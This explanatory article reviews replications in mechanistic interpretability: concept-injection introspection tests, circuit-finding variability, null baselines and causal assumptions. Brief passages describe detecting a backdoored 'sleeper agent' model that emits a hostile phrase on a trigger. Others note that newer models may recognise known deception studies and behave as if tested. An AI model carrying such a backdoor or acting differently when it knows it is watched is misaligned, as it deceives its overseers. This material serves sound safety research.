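| Word associations | Low scores, which the reviewer blamed on a strict test and counted as a success |
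| Changing what the model reports thinking about | Weak but positive effect |
| Telling the model to think about something | Moderate success |
| Facts that need two steps, such as the champagne question | Replacing the final answer worked better than replacing the intermediate step |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic with several steps | Failed |

The reviewer concluded that the core claims had replicated, but the results support a narrower claim. The J-Lens found meaningful content in a second model, but the experiments on multi-step reasoning did not replicate. Those experiments had provided much of the evidence that the reviewer found most convincing in Anthropic's paper. The reviewer suggests that the two-step facts were too easy and that the failures on rhyme and arithmetic may reflect mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. Any of these explanations could be right,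 but until someone tests them, the claim about multi-step reasoning rests mainly on results from Anthropic's own models.

Anthropic chose the reviewer and supplied an early draft, and the reviewer already suspected that a space of this kind existed. But the reviewer audits Google's Gemini models, so they have no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. The review used new code and a different model, which gave it a kind of independence that reading the paper could not. It also lists its failures as well as its successes, so readers can reach a more cautious conclusion than the reviewer did.

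### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues want this kind of scrutiny to become routine. They argue that much useful criticism already exists in forum comments, social media threads and private messages, where newcomers cannot find it. One of their examples is a comment on the forum LessWrong in which a researcher reported testing the Mary-and-John circuit with a stricter method, causal scrubbing, and recovering only fractions of the original logit difference.

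One proposal is a public platform that would complement peer review by letting researchers post criticisms, replications, negative results and unfinished work at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge. Software would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. For instance, if someone showed that a supposed previous-token head usually attends elsewhere, the platform could warn readers about every claim that relied on that label. To encourage people to take part, the platform would credit small contributions and let reviewers build a public record of their work.

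Lan and colleagues answer five objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Practical success is enough, so if a method controls a model well, it works | Someone must define "well", and a test may not represent real use |
| Standards restrict creative research | The guidelines would set only minimum requirements, and the community could remove arbitrary ones |
| Some qualities are too hard to define | The guidelines would avoid fixed thresholds where these depend on the case, and reviewers would report the remaining uncertainty |
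| The field is too young | Early drafts would reveal disagreements, and waiting would leave more work to organise later |
| Methods change too quickly | General approaches such as activation patching are likely to last |

The first reply is convincing, since an intervention can change a model's behaviour as intended even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The drawback of the second and third is that checking a paper against guidelines that cover only minimum requirements would catch missing controls and undisclosed filters, but would do little to show whether a set of traits was too narrow or a conclusion too broad. Those faults caused the agent's two papers to fail in Kirgis and colleagues' study, and finding them would still take a knowledgeable person.

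Lan and colleagues acknowledge a more practical difficulty, that the platform does not yet have the active users it needs. Bai and colleagues measured an average of 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, two independent reviews of each of 100 small results would take about 440 hours. Automated checks could reduce that by catching broken code and mismatched numbers first. The invented team could reduce it further by releasing its prompts, rows and code in a form that a stranger can use, so that the reviewer can spend her time checking whether the head copies the name.

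## What happened when other teams tested published results?

Even a careful reviewer of the invented team's work has only that team's evidence about the head, while a replication adds new evidence. Most of the replications described here upheld a narrower form of the original claim.

### Injected concepts in Claude

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice a change in their own activations. He recorded a model's activations on a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a list of numbers, or vector, for the concept of bread. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, he added the vector to the running total at one layer. The later layers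 therefore received

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

instead of $h$, where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer that first reported an injected concept and then named it correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and claims only that some models have it in some circumstances.

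Anthropic does not release the weights of these models, so outsiders can only try the experiment on a different model. If they get a different result, the cause could be the model or their version of the experiment.

### A null result on Llama

An independent researcher tried the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta has released. The researcher injected two concepts (love, and text in capital letters) at five strengths and applied Lindsey's four conditions. None of the 400 trials met all four, and the model gave no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. The answers were coherent at low strengths but did not name the concept, while at high strengths the model named it in the middle of gibberish. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability to detect injected concepts comes from something specific to Anthropic's training.

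Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested the same model with 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and got a different result. Depending on the layer, Llama claimed to detect an injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. It gave no false alarms in 50 control trials. These rates are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20% because they exclude garbled answers and count related words as correct.

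The choice of layer probably explains much of the disagreement. Lederman and Mahowald got their highest rates by injecting at layer 30. The other researcher also tried layers 70, 90 and 100 but worked mainly at layer 84 of 126, because the best layer in Claude was about two thirds of the way through. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. At that rate, there is about a 6% chance that 400 independent trials would all fail. If half of the answers were garbled, there is about a 25% chance that the remaining 200 would all fail.

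Two concepts are also a small sample. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and found that detection rates varied widely. It put 258 of the concepts in a "failure" group with detection rates below 32%. If Llama's concepts divided the same way, two picked at random would both come from the failure group about 27% of the time.

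### Does a null on another model refute the original?

The null result on Llama does not refute Lindsey's claim, which was about particular Claude models. His own tests included failures. For example, Claude models that had not yet been trained to be assistants showed no net ability to detect injections. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that Opus 4.1 fails the test, or find a fault in the experiment that would produce the 20% result without introspection.

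A null result can be evidence against a broader claim, such as that every large model trained as an assistant will pass Lindsey's test. That evidence is weaker if the experiment could have missed a large effect. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what open models can report about their own computation, therefore uses an equivalence bound, a limit on how large the effect could still be, instead of reporting only that a difference was not significant.

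For an experiment with no successes in $n$ independent trials, a simple upper limit on the success rate $p$ comes from asking which rate would produce such a run of failures only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 400 trials, the limit is about 0.75%. But it applies only to those two concepts at the layers and strengths tested, and repeated trials with the same concept are not fully independent. To save money, the researcher ran a compressed version of the model, with its weights stored in 8 bits, and could not rule out that the compression had caused the null result.

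It now looks unlikely that only Anthropic's training produces the ability, at least for detection. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected injections without false alarms under several prompts. They also tested OLMo, an open model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. OLMo could first tell injections from controls after a stage that trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which is a common method. Lindsey is a co-author of this study, so it is not an independent test of his claim, but Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest the same conclusion.

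### Noticing without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald also reinterpreted the original result, arguing that the models can detect an anomaly without identifying its content. Lindsey had required a model both to detect the injection and to name the concept, but took no position on whether one mechanism does both.

One piece of their evidence is that wrong guesses did not resemble the injected concept. Qwen3-235B, the other open model they tested, made 4,733 wrong guesses, and 74.8% of them were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the marking scheme counted related words as correct, so near misses could not appear among the wrong guesses.

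Their experiments on timing are more convincing. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began its answer, Qwen's detection rate barely changed, but it mentioned the injected concept much less often if the injection had been at a middle or late layer. Correct names also came later in the answer than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, correct names appeared after about 43 words on average and wrong ones after about 12. This fits the idea that the continuing injection gradually pushes the model towards the word as it writes. Lindsey's finding on detection therefore holds in two more models, but naming the concept correctly may be a side effect of the injection.

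### Are small models just saying yes?

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection or confusion?*, a post by a newcomer to the field, tests this in open models with up to 22 billion parameters. It compares the question about injected thoughts with a control question, whether 1+1=3. As the injection got stronger, the logit for "Yes" rose relative to "No" similarly on both questions.

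A general shift like this can look like introspection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Yes" starts 4 points below "No" on the question about injected thoughts and 10 points below it on the sum. An injection that raises "Yes" by 5 points on both questions will change the first answer to "Yes" but leave the second as "No". To a researcher who recorded only the answers, the model would appear to detect injections and still do arithmetic correctly.

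Lindsey had asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections did not make it say yes more often. This rules out a large general shift towards yes, but not one too small to change its answers. Lederman and Mahowald checked for a smaller shift by estimating the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at each layer. On unrelated questions, injections mostly lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no". On the question about injected thoughts, they raised it at least tenfold in many middle layers, even on trials where the model's final answer was no. A general shift towards yes does not explain that difference.

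Macar and colleagues tested the same explanation by reversing vectors. If a vector triggers detection only because it points in a "yes" direction, its opposite should not trigger detection. For pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well, they injected the difference between the two concepts' vectors and then its reverse. Both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs.

However, part of the measured detection rate probably reflects a narrower bias, a tendency to agree with prompts of this form. When Lederman and Mahowald showed an injected model a transcript and asked whether another model had received an injection, at many layers it said yes as often as it did about itself. They then focused on layers where it said yes less often about the other model. Even at one of these layers, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it could feel its hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts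 into a cow. Both rates were lower than for the question about whether Qwen itself had received an injection.

The result in small models therefore narrows the claim but doesn't contradict it. A "yes" from a 22-billion-parameter model is poor evidence of introspection, and the post's author says the experiments have no bearing on larger models. Rerunning Lindsey's code would not have distinguished between these explanations, because it would have repeated the same questions and recorded only the same kind of answers.

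### Two accounts of the same small network

In arguing for auditing, Lan and colleagues cite two contradictory studies of a simpler task, in which a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. One such group consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing the first and then the second. A network with one hidden layer can learn to do this almost perfectly.

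Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each rearrangement $a$, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining rearrangements. On their account, the network converts its two inputs to matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

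The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when the matrices cancel to leave the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is the correct answer.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied similar networks and concluded that they sort rearrangements into cosets, equal-sized blocks based on a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move the top card to third place form a coset. In a simplified version of the mechanism, a neuron adds a number that depends on where the first rearrangement sends the top card and subtracts a number that depends on which place the second rearrangement moves to third. If the two places match, the numbers cancel, and the combined rearrangement sends the top card to third place. Other neurons do the same for other cosets, and only one answer fits them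 all.

Rerunning either team's code would have reproduced that team's numbers. The measurements in both papers could be correct because the two descriptions overlap. A rearrangement of five cards can be written as a five-by-five matrix of zeros and ones, with one column showing where the top card goes. These matrices form a representation. The output of a neuron that responds only to the top card's destination is therefore also a weighted sum of matrix entries, so the neuron would pass a test for representations as well as a test for cosets. The conflict emerged only when a second team analysed the same kind of network in its own way and compared the two explanations.

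Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) went a long way towards reconciling the accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They found that the networks' weights are built from representations, but organised around a small set of vectors that the matrices swap among themselves. The cosets follow from this. If $H$ contains the rearrangements that leave a vector $v$ where it is, then for any $h$ in $H$,

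$$\rho(xh)\,v = \rho(x)\,\rho(h)\,v = \rho(x)\,v$$

All members of the coset $xH$ therefore send $v$ to the same place, so a neuron that depends on that place responds identically to all of them. Chughtai and colleagues correctly found that the networks use representations, and Stander and colleagues that neurons respond to cosets, but both accounts were incomplete.

Besides measuring how well their explanation fitted, Wu and colleagues tested it more strictly by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. This was about three times faster than checking every pair of inputs. For the five-card group, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The new explanation narrows both earlier claims, but it is probably incomplete for the other 55% of networks.

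### Known results with new tools

A replication can also keep the model and change the method of analysis. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found neurons in its MLPs that raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests whether a cross-layer transcoder recovers the known mechanism for this task. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates a model's MLPs using many simpler features. Goodfire found features that favoured larger numbers, but many depended less on the starting year than the original neurons did. One raised the score for 62 even when the war had started in 1790. Another affected the scores only when the starting year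 was 1711. Others, such as one that favoured even years after odd ones, had no obvious link to the task.

This partly confirms the original account. Both teams used GPT-2 small, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement, but the tool or the way Goodfire used it could. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt about 1711, which may explain why one feature responded only to that year. Hanna and colleagues had combined results from several prompts. Until someone repeats Goodfire's analysis with features chosen that way, it gives little reason to doubt the original neurons.

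A team repeated Anthropic's stage-wise model diffing with a different model and a different tool. This method is used to find features that change when a model acquires a new behaviour. The test case was a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until it sees a trigger and then repeats a hostile phrase. Anthropic's researchers retrained the original model's sparse autoencoder by two routes, one introducing the trigger data before the altered model and the other introducing them in the reverse order. The features that changed most on both routes were often connected to the sleeper behaviour.

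The second team used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters instead of one similar to Claude Sonnet. The team also used crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but read several layers at once. It counted a feature as relevant only if the five tokens that activated it most all came from the trigger or the hostile phrase. Of the active features that changed most on both routes, 71% met this standard in at least one of the two final crosscoders.

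This confirms that the method can work in a much smaller model. The team also noticed that the two routes produce different autoencoders, whose features sometimes behave differently. The original report did not specify which autoencoder was analysed.

### What counts as the same mechanism?

A head's number applies only to one set of weights, so an outsider needs another way to recognise the invented team's head in a second model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes that mechanisms in two models can correspond in five ways: function, position, development during training, relations to other parts, and configuration, meaning their geometry. He considers only function strictly necessary.

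Trott tested two of these on heads that attend to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with nine versions of each size that differed only in their random starting point. The heads appeared at about the same time in all of them, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied more, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. He measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output, so the study does not show that the heads share a function.

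In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported that a language model represents the number of characters since the last line break along a smooth curve in its activations. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports a replication that looked for the same representation in open models, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

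The researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict the character count from a layer's activations. A probe's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are only as accurate as always guessing the average.

| Correspondence | Result in seven open models |
|---|---|
| Function | The best probe's R² ranged from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B; nobody intervened to check that the models use the count |
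| Position | The count was clearest in layers 3 to 18, never in the first two layers; Anthropic's peaks were in very early layers |
| Development | Not tested |
| Relations | Not tested |
| Configuration | Three dimensions held 94% to 98% of the variation in six models, and 79% in GPT-2 |

These results confirm that other models represent the count with a similar geometry, but they contradict any general claim that models do so in their earliest layers. GPT-2's weak results are not strong evidence against the mechanism, because the GPT-2 models showed little of the behaviour it is meant to explain. They put line breaks in the right place only 12% to 20% of the time, compared with 71% to 78% for the Gemma 2 models. Size does not explain the gap, because Pythia-410M managed 64% while the much larger GPT-2 XL managed 20%. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more.

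The curve turned clockwise in Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 and anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen, but this reported difference probably means nothing. The researchers drew the curve using principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation but does not determine which end of each axis is positive. Flipping one axis reverses the rotation without changing anything in the model.

Replicators should therefore report which correspondences they tested. "The mechanism replicated" could mean that another model has a part with the same function, or one with the same geometry at the same depth. Similarly, in the outside review of Anthropic's global workspace paper, only some experiments carried over to a second model.

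### Who does this work, and why it is scarce

Much of this work comes from people outside the leading AI companies. Lederman is a philosopher and Mahowald is a linguist. Someone working alone on a small budget got the null result on Llama, and a newcomer wrote the post about small models.

*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out a plan for a team devoted to replicating AI safety research. Its author wrote that nobody had yet systematically tried to review and verify the field's empirical papers, although researchers appeared to agree that some were false or misleading.

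Second Look Research now does some of this work. In summer 2026, it ran a fellowship for replicating research in AI safety, a much broader field than interpretability. Among other things, it found that Google's results on monitoring models' written reasoning still held for GPT-5.5, a more capable model than those in the original study. It also planned a pilot in which a part-time undergraduate would use each new model to rerun experiments the group had already replicated. It expected each paper to cost up to $5,000.

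Its organisers say that published code is often incomplete or uses different settings from the paper, and that writing up a replication can take longer than the programming. They also say that newer models may have been trained on the original paper. A model that recognises the scenario from a well-known study of deception may respond as if it is being tested, in which case the same prompts no longer measure the same thing.

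A replication is also unlikely to lead to a full publication, so experienced researchers usually have better uses for their time. One researcher who had rewritten other teams' experiments from scratch said that this often exposes bugs and poor design choices, but takes a long time and earns little credit. The researcher did it mainly because the code was also useful for a software library.

Computing costs explain less of the scarcity, at least for small results. The team that repeated stage-wise model diffing ran all its training and experiments on a single consumer GPU in under an hour, and Trott analysed his Pythia models on a laptop. The null result on Llama, however, required a rented machine with eight high-end GPUs, and its author could afford to test only two concepts.

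## Can a result pass every check and still be wrong?

The invented team's explanation could be false even if its 62% passes every check so far. Suppose the raw rows and a second type of GPU both give 62%, and a careful reviewer confirms that the code ablates the head as described. Another reasonable analysis might still point to a different part of the model, the same analysis might give an equally impressive figure where no mechanism exists, or a rival explanation might predict the same measurements.

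Replications by other teams sometimes expose these faults, but the original team can look for them before it publishes.

### Thousands of ways to find a circuit

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much a researcher's choices affect the circuit found for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small.

The study varied seven choices: the search method, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the score, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the plan of 18,480 combinations before the main run. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of those produced a circuit.

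A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how they work. The statement gave the circuit's main location (early, middle or late layers) and its size (sparse, moderate or distributed). If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the probability that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

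$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, described a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Two competent analysts could therefore contradict each other about the same model without either making a mistake.

The 73.2% exaggerates the disagreement about location, because much of it comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits with the same number of connections between components, the flip rate was 27.5%. But this figure includes circuits of 5,000 or more connections, which all led to the same statement, probably because they involve most of the model. Without them, Mahale's breakdown by size implies a flip rate of about 45%.

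The choice of score is the most influential of the seven, but the flip rate would still be 59.4% if all analysts used the same one. Standardising any other single choice would lower the rate by about 3 percentage points or less, and standardising the random seed would lower it by only 0.1. A team that repeated its search with new seeds would therefore see almost none of this variation, and a team that reran it on different hardware would see none, because every choice would stay the same.

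The study covers only one model and one task, and it counts every published option equally, although some may be better than others. It also lost analyses unevenly across the four scores, so one score supplied 52% of the circuits instead of a quarter. Mahale planned a second test on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Changing the prompts or the comparison

A circuit can change even if the method stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much each connection in GPT-2 small mattered on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. It was often larger than the average effect when they used a popular shortcut that estimates the effects from gradients instead of running every ablation.

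They then used a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the original prompts with repeats allowed. They drew 100 samples for each task, searched for a circuit in each, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}$$

Bootstrap samples gave an average of 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. Newly generated prompts gave an average of 0.79 and paraphrased prompts 0.80. The bootstrap average is lower because a bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the original prompts on average, so it behaves like a smaller dataset.

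Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In one version of Llama 3.2, two settings of the same method gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the greater-than task, with only about three connections in common. Yet their answers differed from the full model's about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts, so someone who saw only one circuit would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed.

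Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They add that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally good, because some of it may be noise that more data would remove.

A result can also depend on how researchers compare circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of an ordinary model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits had little in common when compared by groups of connections, but much more when compared by the ten highest-scoring attention heads.

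The second result depended on ties. Many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule chose among them. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. If, for example, all 1,024 heads in each model were tied, a rule that took the lowest-numbered heads would choose the same ten in both models, whereas two random selections of ten would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

Features are also sensitive to wording. Ladner and Althoff (2026) found in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that replacing one word with a synonym changed many of the most active features in sparse autoencoders and similar networks, although the language model's prediction also changed for 21% of these edits.

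### Could different circuits be one mechanism?

If a model has several routes that do the same job, different searches may keep different routes, so finding different circuits doesn't necessarily mean the mechanisms differ.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a simple copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. They drew tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control group. They ran three searches for each of the five groups in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

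The circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but so did circuits from repeated searches within one frequency band. Connections found only in one band's circuit also helped with the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also swapped internal values between runs with rare and common tokens, and the model could use either. The differences between circuits therefore seem to come from the search, not from the model using a different method for rare tokens.

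The team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt, to check that its tests could detect a real difference. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected a difference in all six. But the tests could miss an advantage smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy, and they did not check for specialised features inside a component.

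Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from its components, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A circuit may therefore pass the looser test because of parts that its diagram leaves out.

Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were not interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed on which prompts they answered correctly barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

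This is good evidence that the circuits behave differently, but weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms. The least accurate group answered only 51% of prompts correctly. If "correct" means preferring the right name to the wrong one, that is hardly better than guessing, so many of these circuits may have failed to capture the behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and changed the tokens, while Mahale mostly changed the method, so both could be right. Nobody has yet applied the first study's transfer tests to the second study's circuits.

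### Running a set of defensible analyses

Running several defensible analyses and reporting them all is the best protection against a result that depends on one choice. The blog post *The Penlight Tightens* (bigsnarfdude, April 2026) describes a small example.

The blogger had been studying saved versions of OLMo-2-1B from different stages of its training. At step 1,000,000, the difference between the model's average activations on two kinds of prompt was about three times as large as at neighbouring steps. The value of a formula from a theory of how networks learn rose about 53,000-fold, from 14.8 at step 990,000 to 789,264 at step 1,000,000, then fell to 773.9 at step 1,010,000.

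The formula includes an activation function, a simple operation that a network applies to each number. The theory assumes squaring, but OLMo uses a different function. The blogger therefore wrote a plan to retest with five functions, which required the value to be at least ten times its neighbour's.

| Function | Ratio to step 990,000 | Ratio to step 1,010,000 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 82 | 3.7 | Failed the second comparison |
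| SiLU | 0.9 | 1.4 | No spike |
| ReLU | 1.1 | 1.3 | No spike |
| Tanh | 0.4 | 0.6 | No spike |
| Absolute value | Not meaningful, because the baseline was almost zero | Not meaningful | Unusable |

The conclusion was that squaring had produced the giant spike, but the threefold rise in the simpler measure was real. The blogger also dropped a plan to repeat the analysis on a larger model. Recomputing the original figures would have given 53,000 again, because the arithmetic was correct.

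The formula squares the activations and later squares again, so a threefold rise would become $3^4 = 81$-fold. That is close to the 82 in the retest but far below the first figure of 53,000, and the post does not explain the difference. The main conclusion still holds, because the spike disappeared with functions closer to the one OLMo uses.

The invented team could do something similar by combining three kinds of ablation, each applied at every position or only the last, with two sentence templates and both ways of averaging. That makes 24 analyses but only 12 sets of model runs, since the team can average the same rows in two ways. If all 24 figures fall between 50% and 70%, the head matters under every one of these analyses. If they range from 5% to 90%, the 62% figure mostly reflects the team's choice of analysis.

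Choosing the head is also part of the analysis. If the team tried all 144 heads and reported the one with the largest effect, chance probably inflated its measured effect. The team should choose the head using one set of prompts and measure its effect on a second, held-out set, which will usually give a lower but more reliable figure.

### What would the method find in a network that has learned nothing?

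In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis of the time but deliberately left out the usual correction for running many tests at once, and found parts of the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content. Tests of attention heads could produce false positives in the same way. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a real effect and a team tested each at the 5% significance level, about seven would pass by chance.

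*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem and that correcting for multiple tests only partly solves it. It cites studies in which probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Because such a network has learned nothing, any explanation of what it learned must be false.

The proposed remedy is a null baseline, the same analysis applied where no real mechanism should be found. A team that wants to know whether a trained network represents some property would

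1. choose a measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy;
2. make $B$ copies of the network with the same design but random weights;
3. run the whole analysis on each copy, including any search or training of probes;
4. count how many copies score at least as high as the trained network.

If that count is $k$, the *p*-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

A small *p*-value means that random weights rarely give such a good result. The smallest possible *p*-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, with 20 random networks and about 1% with 100.

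The paper tries this on BERT, a language model from Google. In the first experiment, a probe used the activations in each layer to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. Randomised layers mix up the information in the words without destroying it, so a probe can still use words such as "awful" to recognise a negative review.

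The experiment shows that a probe's success is poor evidence that the network computed the sentiment, because much of the necessary information was already in the input. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, although it never became significant. When the task was to identify parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did beat the random networks.

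A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than the random ones. Because both models had the same embeddings, the comparison separated what the later layers had learned from the information already in the embeddings.

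A team therefore has to choose a baseline that fits its claim. Completely random weights would be a poor baseline for the invented team because an untrained model has no real preference for Mary over John, so the original logit difference would be close to zero and the percentage lost could be almost anything. A better control would be to ablate each of the other 143 heads in the same way. If three of them reduce the logit difference by at least as much as the team's head does, the *p*-value is (1 + 3) / (1 + 143), or 2.8%.

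That calculation works only if the team chose its head for a reason other than the size of its effect. If it picked the head with the largest effect, no other head can match it, and the *p*-value will always be 0.7%. Ranking the heads again on held-out prompts avoids this.

The baseline also has to resemble the real result in every respect except the mechanism. Mahale compared the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same sizes. Overall, statements from the random circuits were more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7% against 73.2%. But large random circuits touch every component, so they all lead to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the random ones flipped 42.3% of the time and the discovered ones 27.5%. The overall comparison would have wrongly suggested that the searches did worse than random selection.

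### Two explanations that fit the same interventions

Beating a null baseline shows that an effect exists, but not which explanation of it is right. A result is non-identifiable when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well and collecting more evidence of the same kind would not distinguish between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using a network small enough to check by hand.

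The network's input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. A researcher looks for the circuit in the usual way, by setting everything outside a proposed circuit to zero and checking whether the output still equals X. The circuit containing only A passes, as do the one containing only B and the one containing both.

Testing more inputs won't help, because the researcher has already tried both possible inputs, 0 and 1. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the correct answer, which is A and B together, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. The researcher can distinguish the explanations by forcing one part to take a value it would not normally have.

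| Test | Real network | Prediction of "only A" | Prediction of "only B" | Prediction of "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, with A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, with B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts predicts all four outputs. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal the difference. Language models contain duplicate routes, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally copy the right name.

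The same problem can arise when explaining a single head. Suppose every prompt in the invented experiment puts the correct name first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The head might copy the name that appears only once, or it might copy the name that comes first. Both explanations fit the 62%, and every ablation on these prompts would have the same effect under either.

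The team can test whether the head copies the unrepeated name or the first name with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The head should favour Mary if it copies the unrepeated name and John if it copies the first. The most useful extra test is therefore one where rival explanations lead to different predictions, and the team should write down both predictions before running it.

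### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Readers can suggest rival explanations more easily if the team says what it has assumed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that mechanistic interpretability should adopt a habit from economics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the conditions under which their evidence supports the claim. They propose five requirements:

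1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, the abstract names the strategy that supports the claim.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, the authors test it, show how the result would change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

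For the Mary-and-John circuit, the list might include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route the model uses to solve the task, that patching does not activate a normally idle route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The second is particularly worth testing because of the backup heads.

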